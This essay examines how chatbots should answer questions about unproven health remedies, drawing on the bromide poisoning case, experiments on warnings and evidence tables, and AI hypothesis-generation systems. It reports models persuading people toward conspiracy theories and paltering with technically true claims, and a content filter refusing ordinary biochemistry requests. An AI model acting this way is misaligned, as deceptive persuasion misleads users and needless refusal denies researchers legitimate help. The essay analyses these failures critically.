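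As he recovered, he said he had read that table salt, sodium chloride, was bad for his health, and was surprised to find advice only on eating less sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he experimented on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The idea had some basis in chemistry. Chlorine and bromine are in the same column of the periodic table, and chloride and bromide ions each carry a single negative charge, so one can replace the other in many compounds and reactions. Bromide can therefore replace chloride in settings such as cleaning products, but the man needed to know whether it could do so in food.

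Bromide can't replace chloride in the diet, partly because the body handles the two similarly. The gut absorbs bromide readily, the kidneys retain it much as they retain chloride, and it enters nerve cells through some of the same channels and dampens their activity. The body takes about 12 days to clear half of a dose, so bromide builds up in someone who eats it every day. Manufacturers once put it in over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety, and bromide poisoning may have accounted for up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century.

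A man who had avoided chloride for three months appeared to have an unusually high level of it in his first hospital blood test because the sensor also responds to bromide. A bromide-specific test later measured 1,700 milligrams per litre of blood, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well at a check-up two weeks after he left.

Nobody knows exactly what the patient asked ChatGPT or what it replied, because the doctors never had access to the conversation. They infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read on ChatGPT that chloride can be swapped for bromide, and they think the reply was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. He may never have mentioned food, or he may have ignored a warning. He had already decided to give up chloride before he consulted ChatGPT, so it may have supplied only the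 substitute.

The doctors themselves asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This shows that an early version of ChatGPT could give the dangerous answer when asked without context, though the man may have seen a different reply.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI, when asked about the case, pointed to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In the KFF poll, however, 65% of people who had used AI for health said that at least a minor reason for doing so was that they considered its information as reliable as a health professional's.

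Newer chatbots may handle the question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) reports that four chatbots answered a question about replacing salt without repeating the bromide error. However, the man's exact words are lost, so nobody can repeat his question. Illingworth thinks the problem now is that chatbots leave things out of otherwise good answers.

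## What to put in the answer: evidence, counter-arguments and warnings

If a chatbot's account of a remedy misleads mainly by what it leaves out, the obvious fix is to add to the answer. A developer could put the same warning about AI under every reply or have the model add facts about the particular remedy. The warning is easier to add because writing it requires no knowledge of the remedy.

### Warnings about the chatbot

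Many chatbots already display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with more detailed warnings in an experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the line, at the bottom of a simulated chat window. Four other groups first went through a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models, with an example of a health conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the reply. The cards covered general risks for some groups and health-specific risks for others. Two of the four groups also read about why models err, for instance because they generate text by probability. The researchers call this "mechanistic explanation", but it explains how the model works, not how a remedy acts on the body.

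Everyone then read the same five health conversations and rated their trust in chatbots for health information. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 in the group that saw only the line and 2.73 in the groups that saw cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining why models err may have lowered it a little further, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

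Lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted chatbots too much before, and this experiment didn't ask participants to tell good answers from bad ones. A reader who trusts chatbots less may discount the sentence reporting a failed trial as well as the sentence about the enzyme. The most encouraging result is that the cards narrowed a gap in trust. Without them, people who knew least about language models trusted them most. But participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card and answer questions about it, which few commercial chatbots would require. Many wrote afterwards that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

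Shorter warnings seem to have less effect. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science* (*Journal of Science Communication*, 2026), showed 508 people in Germany a chatbot conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some of them first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. This warning did not detectably change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. More than half of the participants later failed a check of whether they remembered the warning, but excluding them did not change the result.

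People also overlook labels that name AI as the author. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. For 383 of them, a note directly below the text identified ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, as the writer. Only 159 of these readers (41.5%) later recalled that the text had named a source, and 135 (35%) correctly identified it as ChatGPT or AI. On average, readers with and without the note rated the text about equally trustworthy and reported about the same intention to act on it.

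Participants also drafted a WhatsApp message passing the information on to a friend, and 17 of the 569 who wrote one (3%) mentioned AI. König and colleagues describe this as the rate among people who had noticed the note, but the 569 include people who never saw it. If all 17 were in the half who were shown the note, the rate there was about 6%, which is still low.

The texts in both German experiments were accurate, so readers who ignored the warnings came to no harm. Ideally, a warning would make people doubt bad answers more than good ones. Lin and Zhang tested for this in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, with 433 people and eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Labeling the text as AI-generated made true posts less credible and false ones more credible, though with so few posts, the result may not hold for others. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels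 on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), people retained 17% less of a good public health message when they learned at the outset that AI had helped write it.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because an AI label identifies a text's author and readers have to guess what that implies about its truth. Some will guess that a machine is careless and others that it is objective.

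### The disclaimer on American supplements

American supplement makers have worked under a similar arrangement since the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA). A company may make a *structure/function claim*, a statement about how an ingredient affects the structure or function of the body, without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may also describe the documented mechanism by which the ingredient maintains that structure or function. The company must have evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading, and it may not claim that the product treats a disease. It can therefore write "supports healthy memory" on a label, but not "treats Alzheimer's disease."

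In return, the company must print a disclaimer. It begins "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration," as quoted in the National Law Review, and adds that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease.

A shopper learns from that wording what a government agency has not done, but nothing about what happened when people took the product. The same words appear on a supplement that nobody has tested and on one that failed in several trials. A shopper could also take "has not been evaluated" to mean that approval is coming. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded in *Health Affairs* in 2015 that these disclaimers do not reliably communicate what they are supposed to.

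FDA rules require the disclaimer on every label panel that carries a claim. In December 2025, the FDA (2025) announced that it was considering amending this requirement and would not enforce it in the meantime. In its letter to the industry, the FDA acknowledged that it had rarely, if ever, enforced it. Companies must still put the disclaimer somewhere on the label and link it to each claim. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association, has since petitioned for a rule confirming that a boxed disclaimer on one panel is enough if each claim points to it.

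Most chatbots don't meet even this reduced requirement. They show a general warning at the bottom of the chat window, which isn't tied to any particular claim and is the same whether the reply is about a capital city or a cancer treatment.

### Results with and without the remedy

A more specific fix is to show what happened to people who took the remedy and to similar people who did not. People who take vitamin C for a cold usually recover and may credit the vitamin, because they seldom think of the colds that went away untreated. Psychologists call this mistake the *illusion of causality*. To avoid it, a reader needs a *contingency table*, which shows how many people improved and how many did not, both with the remedy and without it.

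*Reducing demand for ineffective health remedies* (MacFarlane, Hurlstone and Ecker, 2018) tested such tables on 245 Australian students. Using money from the researchers, the students could bid up to $5 for a tube of multivitamin tablets. The product description included common health claims and a popular pseudo-scientific explanation of why supplements work, so the students were in much the same position as someone reading a chatbot's rationale.

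The control group read only that there was insufficient evidence to recommend for or against multivitamins, the kind of cautious phrase health agencies use. Its average bid was 199 cents. The table shows how much the other groups' bids differed from this, after adjustment for the students' attitudes to supplements.

| What the students read | Difference in bid (cents) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
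| "Countless people" had benefited | −5 | −54 to 44 |
| 3 in 4 people benefited, with no comparison | +45 | −3 to 94 |
| 3 in 4 benefited, and 3 in 4 on a sugar pill | −33 | −82 to 15 |
| The same, plus a reason why the vitamins add nothing | −62 | −111 to −13 |
| 3 in 4 benefited, but only 1 in 4 on a sugar pill | +47 | −2 to 96 |

Only the table combined with a reason clearly lowered the bids, by 23% in simple averages. The reason was that most modern diets already supply enough vitamins, unless a person has a specific deficiency. MacFarlane and colleagues suggest that a table may work only with such a reason, which takes the place of the old belief. The data don't establish this, because the two groups that saw equal results differed by 29 cents, which could easily be chance with about 41 students in each. Both groups also read a flat statement that multivitamins have no benefit for the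 general population, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that statement from the effect of the numbers.

Another limitation is that students who won the auction paid their own bid, so someone who valued the tablets at $3 would do best to bid about $1.50. The researchers told students to bid what the tablets were worth to them, but some may have realized that bidding less was better. Every group faced the same rule, so the comparison between groups stands, but the bids may understate what students would have paid in a shop.

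The lesson did not carry over to other products. In a second auction, for sweets with and without added vitamins, the groups did not differ detectably. The researchers also told students that 4 in 5 people had benefited from a fictional nausea drug, without giving placebo results for comparison. Students who had just seen a full table were no better than others at recognising that they couldn't judge the drug from this. They did rate placebo results as more important for future purchases, but evidently didn't notice when they were missing. This is less of a problem for a chatbot than for a public health campaign, because a chatbot can repeat the comparison in every answer.

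*Countering demand for ineffective health remedies* (MacFarlane, Hurlstone and Ecker, 2020) repeated the test in two experiments, one online with imaginary money and one in a laboratory with real money. The table and reason together lowered bids by 22%, almost the same as the earlier figure. A warning, based on trial results, that multivitamins can cause harm lowered bids by 32%. All three together lowered them by 50%.

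A chatbot could copy this only for remedies with good evidence of harm, and Howick and colleagues found in their survey that reviews of "alternative" treatments rarely measured harm. When nobody has measured a remedy's harms, the chatbot can say that the remedy's safety is unknown, but that may affect readers less than a finding of harm would.

The reason that helped in these experiments was a mechanism explaining why extra vitamins would *not* improve the health of people who already get enough, and it came with trial results that agreed with it. A model that is good at writing plausible biology could write similar explanations to help readers accept a disappointing result. But it can probably invent a reason for failure as easily as a reason for success, so the trial result has to come from evidence, and the explanation should not claim more than that evidence supports.

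### Telling the model to be accurate

Developers can also instruct the model to be truthful without changing the format. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this outside medicine in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

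With permission to lie, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against one. In the next experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, about as much as before, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. When it argued for a theory, the share of its checked claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

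Part of this improvement came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its persuasive effect was 64% of what it had been before the instruction.

A model limited almost entirely to true statements could still move people towards a false conclusion. In the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which became more common in the simulated shop after training on human approval. They distinguish the *local* truth of each claim from the *global* truth of the conclusion the claims support.

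Telling a model to be accurate will probably help less with supplements than it did with conspiracy theories. Few true facts support the claim that the moon landing was faked, and a model that looks for them soon finds facts that contradict it. But the literature reports hundreds of biological activities for curcumin, so a model can fill a page with accurate statements in its favour without mentioning any results in patients.

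Suppose a checker scores an answer by the share of its statements that are true. A rationale made of five true statements about curcumin scores 100%. If the model adds a sixth, correctly reporting that a trial in patients found no benefit, the score is still 100%. This scoring method therefore doesn't reward a model for including the trial result, even though it is the most important fact.

The instruction therefore has to apply to the whole answer. A developer could tell the model that whenever it explains how a remedy might work, it must also report whether anyone has tested the remedy in people with the condition, and what they found. In the experiment with brand and generic drug names, reminding models of a relevant fact worked well, but somebody had to know beforehand which fact to supply. Here the missing fact is nearly always the same kind, so one standing instruction could cover most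 remedies.

Requiring a model to mention a trial could backfire, because the model may make one up, as chatbots in several audits did with references. The model needs access to a reliable index of trials and must be allowed to report that it found none. The answer should also distinguish "no trial found" from "trials found no benefit", because a reader can act on the difference.

Developers' choices can make a large difference. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four models to argue for the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14 points. GPT-5.2 may not resist in the same way when a user asks "How might this herb help memory?", because that isn't a request to promote a falsehood.

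### The order of the answer, the weakest link and the case against

The best place for the outcome evidence is probably before the mechanism. If Koehler is right that explaining a claim involves temporarily assuming it is true, a reader who sees the mechanism first spends several sentences imagining that the remedy works before learning that it may not. People also stop reading early, and would then miss a qualification at the end, where it often appeared in Copilot's replies in the Tokyo audit. But a person who asked *how* a herb might work may feel that the reply is dodging the question. Keeping the evidence to two or three sentences limits this problem.

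Naming the weakest link in the mechanism should help for a different reason. Readers seem to check an explanation against what they already know, and few know, for example, whether a given compound reaches the brain, so the answer can supply that knowledge. A good candidate for the weakest link is the step from results in cell cultures or mice to effects in people.

However, a seller can respond to a weak link by claiming to have fixed it, as makers of curcumin have done with formulations they advertise as better absorbed. A reader who remembers only that ordinary curcumin is poorly absorbed might buy one of these. And in CAST, the investigators had confirmed every link except the last, yet the drugs still killed people. An answer can use the weakest link to help explain a trial's result or the lack of one, but it should still state the result or say that there is none.

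The evidence for presenting the case against a claim is more direct. In the first three conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o lowered belief by 11 to 13 points when it argued against a theory, with or without the instruction to be truthful. In the fourth, Claude, Gemini and Grok lowered it by 17 to 25 points. Corrections worked even after a model had argued for a theory. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. These corrections rebutted false statements, though, and a rationale for a supplement may contain none. In Palod and colleagues' test with science problems, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against an answer than when they saw a one-sided argument, although the difference could have been due to chance.

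The case against a remedy should consist of results from human studies wherever there are any. If a model instead wrote a mechanism of harm, such as curcumin speeding up the growth of amyloid fibres, the reader would have to choose between two unproven mechanisms. A "pros and cons" layout makes a laboratory finding and a failed trial look equally important by giving them one line each.

### One answer, rewritten

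Suppose a user asks how orvane leaf, an invented supplement, might help with memory loss. A typical speculative answer would be:

> Orvane leaf contains orvanol, a compound that slows the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. Brain cells use acetylcholine to form memories, and people with Alzheimer's disease have less of it. Orvane leaf may support memory by keeping more acetylcholine available. The leaf is also an antioxidant, which could help protect brain cells.

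Suppose also that orvanol slows the enzyme in a dish, that nobody has measured how much of it reaches the human brain, and that researchers have run one small trial. With that evidence stated, the answer could become:

> No good evidence shows that orvane leaf helps with memory loss. In the only trial, 12 of 40 people who took it for six months did better on a memory test at the end, and so did 12 of 40 who took a dummy pill. People often do better the second time they take a test, which may be why some improved in both groups. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. The theory is that orvanol, a compound in the leaf, slows the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, a chemical that brain cells use to form memories. Researchers have seen orvanol slow the enzyme in a dish, but nobody has shown that enough of it reaches the brain when a person swallows a capsule, and this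 is the weakest step in the theory. Nausea affected 6 of the 40 people on orvane leaf and 2 of the 40 on the dummy pill, a difference that could be due to chance.

The biology is almost the same in both versions, and a fact-checker might pass every sentence of either. Mentioning the trial's size matters because, with 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in improvement runs from about 20 percentage points in favour of the leaf to 20 against it. A formal certainty rating, such as GRADE's "low", would be shorter, but most readers would need it explained.

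The rewrite rests partly on experiments and partly on judgement.

| Part of the rewrite | Basis |
|---|---|
| Results with and without the leaf | Tests with multivitamins, where bids clearly fell only when the answer also gave a reason |
| A reason why both groups improved | Tests of a different reason (that diets supply enough vitamins), and only together with the results |
| Side effects | A test with multivitamins, which had stronger evidence of harm than this trial provides |
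| Evidence before mechanism | Judgement, supported by research on how explaining a claim raises belief in it |
| The weakest step | Judgement |
| The trial's size | Judgement |
| Mechanism kept, antioxidant claim dropped | Judgement: the user asked for a mechanism, and the second one was vague |
| No general warning about AI | Judgement, informed by tests in which short warnings and labels had little effect |

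The tests measured what students and online participants would pay for multivitamins, so even the entries based on them involve some extrapolation to a worried person reading about memory loss. It was also easier to argue against multivitamins, because the message could state flatly that they had no benefit, while one small trial isn't enough to say that about orvane leaf.

The rewrite is more than twice as long as the original. If it has to be shorter, the details of the enzyme can be left out unless the user is a pharmacologist, but the side effects should stay.

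If there had been no trial, the model should shorten the opening paragraph to something like "I found no trial of orvane leaf in people with memory loss, so nobody knows whether it helps." It should write this only after searching for trials, and should then say in the paragraph on side effects that nobody has measured those either.

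## Producing hypotheses that can be checked

If nobody has tested orvane leaf for memory loss, a patient has no good reason to take it, but a pharmacologist may have a good reason to study it. Speculation helps the pharmacologist when it points to a gap in what is known, proposes a specific mechanism to fill it, and predicts a result that might not occur. Somebody must also be able to run the test. For the invented leaf, a model could write:

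> In a dish, 50 nanomoles per litre of orvanol halves the activity of the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. Nobody has measured how much orvanol reaches the human brain. If the leaf acts through this enzyme, healthy volunteers should have about 50 nanomoles per litre in their spinal fluid two hours after a 500-milligram dose. A concentration below 5 nanomoles per litre would count strongly against the idea.

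A laboratory with volunteers and the right equipment could test this hypothesis almost as written. Even a negative result could save the cost of a six-month trial. A patient could read the same paragraph as evidence that the leaf reaches the brain and as advice on how much to take, but having a good week after taking it at home wouldn't show whether orvanol had reached the spinal fluid. The dose, timing and concentration make the idea testable, but they also make it look better established than a vague claim about supporting memory. In Saporta's experiments, specific mechanisms made people more willing to buy a product even when the mechanisms were false.

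Much speculation about remedies makes no prediction that could fail. Supporters of curcumin, for example, can claim a benefit whether amyloid fibres grow or dissolve. Developers can ask a model for a prediction that could fail, as Okonkwo and colleagues did when they required each hypothesis to state which experimental result would refute it. But models can supply one even for a poor idea. In that study, hypotheses scored highest for testability when the models were given only the enzyme and almost always wrote about the wrong disease. Researchers therefore also need a way to choose which testable hypotheses are worth testing.

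### Checking each claim against what is known

One way to choose between hypotheses is to check how much of each rests on published evidence. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* with a benchmark called TruthHypo. They took 1,350 relationships between chemicals, genes and diseases from papers published in 2024 or later, excluding any pair that earlier papers had already linked. They then added 674 pairs with no known relationship. For each pair, a model had to propose a positive relationship, a negative one or none.

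The models answered either from their training alone or with papers published before 2023, a knowledge graph, or both. GPT-4o did best, answering 67% correctly when given both. Always giving the most common answer for each type of pair would have scored 41%, slightly more than the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored when given both.

Without that help, the models were hardly better at spotting links than a program that always proposes one. Xiong and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are real with the share of real links that the model finds. For chemicals and genes, that program would score 80%, and the four models scored between 80% and 83%.

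The researchers' checking method, KnowHD, has four steps:

1. A language model splits the hypothesis and the reasoning behind it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, a search program finds the most relevant papers published before 2023, along with any links in the knowledge graph between the things that the claim mentions.
3. A language model decides whether this material fully supports the claim.
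4. The program calculates a score:

groundedness = number of supported claims ÷ number of all claims

Hypotheses with higher groundedness scores were more accurate. With both kinds of help, GPT-4o-mini was right for about 61% of the chemical and gene pairs overall. Where its groundedness was above 80%, it was right for about 73%, so more than a quarter of its best-supported hypotheses were still wrong.

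Xiong and colleagues also used the score to select hypotheses. GPT-4o-mini wrote five for each pair, and the researchers kept the one KnowHD scored highest. This raised accuracy across all three types of pair from 59.9% to 63.4%. When the model had no outside sources, taking the most common of its five answers worked better (61.9%) than taking the best-grounded one (59.8%).

In a test with free-form hypotheses, two experts compared 54 pairs, each with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis. The well-grounded hypotheses scored 84% on average and the poorly grounded ones 41%, but the experts judged the well-grounded one more likely to be true only 59% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.027 matches a one-sided test that treats the 108 judgements as independent. Both experts judged the same 54 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

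KnowHD works least well on new ideas. A claim that is new enough to be worth testing usually has no source, so KnowHD penalizes it as it would an invented fact. KnowHD would select a hypothesis that restates five known facts, which scores 100%, over one with four well-supported background claims and one new claim, which scores 80%. The score also gives every claim equal weight, so three sentences of textbook biology can offset a lack of evidence that a compound reaches the brain.

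A developer could reduce this problem by scoring only the background claims and listing the new claim separately as the one to test. The program would also need to distinguish untested claims from those that experiments have contradicted, because KnowHD treats both as unsupported.

### Models that criticise their own ideas

A model can also evaluate its hypotheses and try again. *BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 177 relationships involving diabetes that first appeared in papers published in 2024. GPT-4o-mini had to predict the type of relationship, such as "treat" or "cause", using only papers and data from before 2024. One module searched this material and proposed a hypothesis. A second module searched again, gave feedback and scored how reasonable the hypothesis was, from 0 to 100. The program repeated these steps until the score reached a set threshold or it ran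 out of attempts.

| Set-up | Proposals that matched the later paper |
|---|---|
| Proposal without evaluation | 33.9% |
| Evaluation, threshold 30 | 32.8% |
| Evaluation, threshold 50 | 38.4% |
| Evaluation, threshold 70 | 33.9% |
| Evaluation, threshold 90 | 31.1% |
| No agent, model simply given relevant older articles | 43.4% |

Self-evaluation produced a gain at only one of the four thresholds, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it notably improves performance. The gain was about eight more matches out of 177, which could be due to chance. Giving the model relevant articles and asking once worked better than any version with self-evaluation, although about 7% of those proposals repeated relationships already in the database. When the two self-evaluation modules had separate memories instead of a shared one, the share of matches fell to between 18% and 26%.

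One of the paper's examples shows how self-evaluation can fail when an idea has no direct support. The program proposed that heavy metals cause diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, through oxidative stress and inflammation. It found no paper connecting the metals to the disease. A broader search returned five papers about metals and oxidative stress, which dealt with cancer, kidney damage, a worm, an alga and herbal antioxidants. The evaluating module still gave the hypothesis 75 out of 100 and called it plausible and new. It counted the lack of evidence in the hypothesis's favour, as a sign of novelty, and apparently hardly counted it against the hypothesis. Oxidative stress and inflammation are so common that an evaluator that accepts them as a sufficient link will reject very few hypotheses.

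*BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system of the same name. Some of its agents (models with assigned roles) search the literature and a knowledge graph, and another writes a hypothesis. A critic then scores it for novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability. Other agents look for evidence to address the weakest points and rewrite the hypothesis, for up to three rounds.

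On 300 pairs from TruthHypo, BioDisco correctly identified whether the relationship was positive or negative for 90% of chemical-gene pairs, 83% of gene-gene pairs, and 82% of disease-gene pairs. These figures are well above GPT-4o's 67%, but Ke and colleagues left out every pair with no relationship, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The test also didn't measure whether BioDisco can recognize that no relationship exists, which may be the correct conclusion for an unproven remedy.

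BioDisco may also have found some of the answers in its searches, because Ke and colleagues let it search papers published up to December 2024, and TruthHypo draws its relationships from papers published from the start of that year. They separated the dates more strictly in a second test, in which the model's training ended in 2021, its searches ended in 2022, and the 134 target hypotheses came from papers published in August 2023. BioDisco's hypotheses had a median similarity in meaning of 0.68 to the published ones, compared with 0.34 between published hypotheses on different topics. But two hypotheses on the same topic will usually be similar by this measure, even if one predicts an increase and the other a decrease.

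Nine specialists in immunology and heart disease rated some of BioDisco's hypotheses before and after rewriting. The rewritten ones seemed more novel but not necessarily easier to verify. For example, the first version of a hypothesis about the gene GPR153 and damaged blood vessels proposed a single signalling pathway. The rewritten version added another gene and possible interactions with two more pathways. A more detailed mechanism gives a laboratory more to measure, but each added step could also be wrong.

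Ke and colleagues accept that matching later papers is an imperfect measure, since a hypothesis can be valuable to a field even if experiments disprove it. They did not test any of BioDisco's hypotheses in a laboratory.

### AI proposals that reached the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini models, has produced several ideas that researchers then tested. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed 30 of the system's top candidates and chose five for testing. Three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia, and one of the three they tested, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

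KIRA6 halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomoles per litre and of two others at 870 and 1,750. It halved the growth of a line of non-leukaemia cells at 180. Gottweis and colleagues regard the 18-fold gap between the first leukaemia line and the non-leukaemia cells as promising, but a dose strong enough to halve the growth of the other two leukaemia lines would probably do more damage to the non-leukaemia cells.

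Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, shows how little a test in a dish may mean for a patient. The drug inhibited most of the leukaemia cell lines at very low concentrations, in one case only 2 nanomoles per litre. But an earlier phase II trial, which tests a drug in a limited number of patients, had found that binimetinib on its own did little for people with a certain type of this leukaemia who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist reasonably proposed testing it in newly treated patients instead. But in a later analysis, the system identified frail, heavily treated patients as a suitable group, without any new trial to suggest that the drug would work better in them.

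In a second project, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how chemical changes that control gene activity might contribute to scarring of the liver. It suggested three types of drug, and a scientist on the team chose two more after reading the literature. The researchers tested all five types on organoids, miniature livers grown from human stem cells. Two of the AI's three types reduced scarring without harming the cells, while neither of the scientist's did. This comparison is weak, because three types picked at random from the five would include both effective ones 30% of the time.

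One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that had already reduced liver scarring in rodents. The researchers added the drugs at the same time as the chemical that triggers scarring, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scars, but many patients already have scars when they start treatment. The organoids also lacked immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for this condition looked promising in earlier tests but failed in clinical trials.

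Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. It proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris. *Robin* (2025) reports that the drug ripasudil increased this clearance more than any other compound tested. Other researchers had already suggested drugs of the same class for the wet form of the disease, but using one for the dry form, and the reason for doing so, were new. Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026) quotes the summary of the final paper in *Nature*, which describes a follow-up experiment, proposed by Robin, in which ripasudil increased the activity of a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. This may be part of the mechanism. According to FutureHouse (2025), Robin's second candidate, KL001, had never been used in humans.

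The table shows how far the published tests of these proposals had gone.

| Proposed drug | Disease | Most advanced test of the AI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Binimetinib | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Leukaemia cells in a dish |
| KIRA6 | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Leukaemia cells in a dish |
| Vorinostat | Liver fibrosis | Human liver organoids |
| Ripasudil | Dry macular degeneration | Human retinal cells in a dish |
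| KL001 | Dry macular degeneration | Human retinal cells in a dish |

When *Nature* published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers in May 2026, Nature Asia noted that the proposed treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. No results from patients treated on the basis of these proposals appear to have come out since. Doctors already use binimetinib, vorinostat and ripasudil for other conditions, which makes it easier to start a trial, but also easier for a patient to get one of these drugs after reading that an AI system found a treatment.

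### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish and revise rules for how their models should behave. Neither company's rules ban speculation about remedies. Since early 2025, OpenAI has told its models in the Model Spec not to mislead users, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user understands. The models should also express uncertainty when it matters. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, and to volunteer information that a user would probably want.

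By these standards, a model that explains how a herb might protect memory should also mention the failed trials, even if the user asked only about the mechanism. But Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere statements, and exempts brainstorming and answers within a framework that is clear from the context. A pharmacologist who writes "Suppose it works" has set up such a framework, but a patient may type the same words and take the reply as evidence. The exemption is sensible, but it requires the model to infer which kind of user is asking.

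Developers also need to measure whether models follow such rules. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by 262 physicians. Another model checks each reply against the criteria and adds or subtracts points. Its seven themes include handling uncertainty, asking for missing context, and adapting a reply to a health professional or a member of the public. These three are relevant to speculative questions, but no theme is about speculation itself, so a good overall score doesn't show that a model will mention the trials when somebody asks how a herb might work. A physician could write a one-sentence criterion that gives points for accurately stating what trials in people have found, or that there are none.

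### Refuse, speculate, or speculate with the evidence

A developer could have a chatbot refuse to propose mechanisms for unproven remedies. This would stop it from giving a patient a persuasive case for a useless supplement, but it would also block legitimate research. Okonkwo and colleagues had to drop Claude Sonnet as a judge of their hypotheses because its content filter caused refusals 14% of the time, although the hypotheses were about ordinary biochemistry and disease. A rule against speculating about remedies would probably also block many harmless requests, though that filter wasn't designed for this purpose.

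Refusal would especially harm people with rare diseases. For nearly all the pairs that Okonkwo and colleagues studied, no paper mentioned both the enzyme and the rare disease, so a chatbot that required published evidence could have discussed almost none of them. Large trials are also hard to run when a disease has few patients. A parent of a child with such a disease may want an idea to take to a specialist or a research group, and a refusal gives them none. It may also lead them to a clinic that sells unproven treatments and is willing to speculate.

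Researchers benefit when a chatbot speculates freely, because they can supply the missing evidence and discard bad ideas. In the leukaemia project, specialists chose eight single drugs from Co-Scientist's suggestions, and four had little or no effect even in a dish. A patient who asks a chatbot the same question has no specialists to review its suggestions and no laboratory to test them. People with rare diseases may be most at risk, since they often have no proven treatment to compare with the speculative one.

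The best default is to speculate and also state the evidence, as the rewritten orvane answer does. Two extra sentences about trials take a researcher little time to read and give a patient the most important fact. For a rare disease, the answer could also name the next experiment and the kind of research group that could run it, while making clear that the lack of a trial is no reason to try the treatment at home. A model should still refuse to give doses or instructions when acting on an untested idea could cause serious harm, for example by replacing an effective cancer treatment.

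This policy depends on the model finding the evidence. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and lacks access to many negative results. A consumer chatbot with the same limits could report finding no trial when a failed one is behind a paywall or was never published. It should therefore list the sources it searched and not present an empty search as proof that nobody has tested the remedy.

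A chatbot could instead try to identify researchers and speculate freely only for them. But patients can use technical language, and anyone can claim to be a pharmacologist. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who ask how a remedy might work are researchers, and that a chatbot recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of everyone else for researchers. It would speculate freely for 18 researchers and 49 other people, so nearly three-quarters of this group would not be researchers. These numbers are invented, but the problem will arise whenever researchers are a small minority of the people asking.

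Developers can control access to specialist systems more easily than to general chatbots. FutureHouse has published Robin's code for anyone to use, but a developer could instead admit only selected research groups. This would make readers more likely to be able to test a hypothesis, but it would also exclude independent researchers and families affected by rare diseases. Developers of general chatbots can't select users this way, so their chatbots should state the evidence to everyone.
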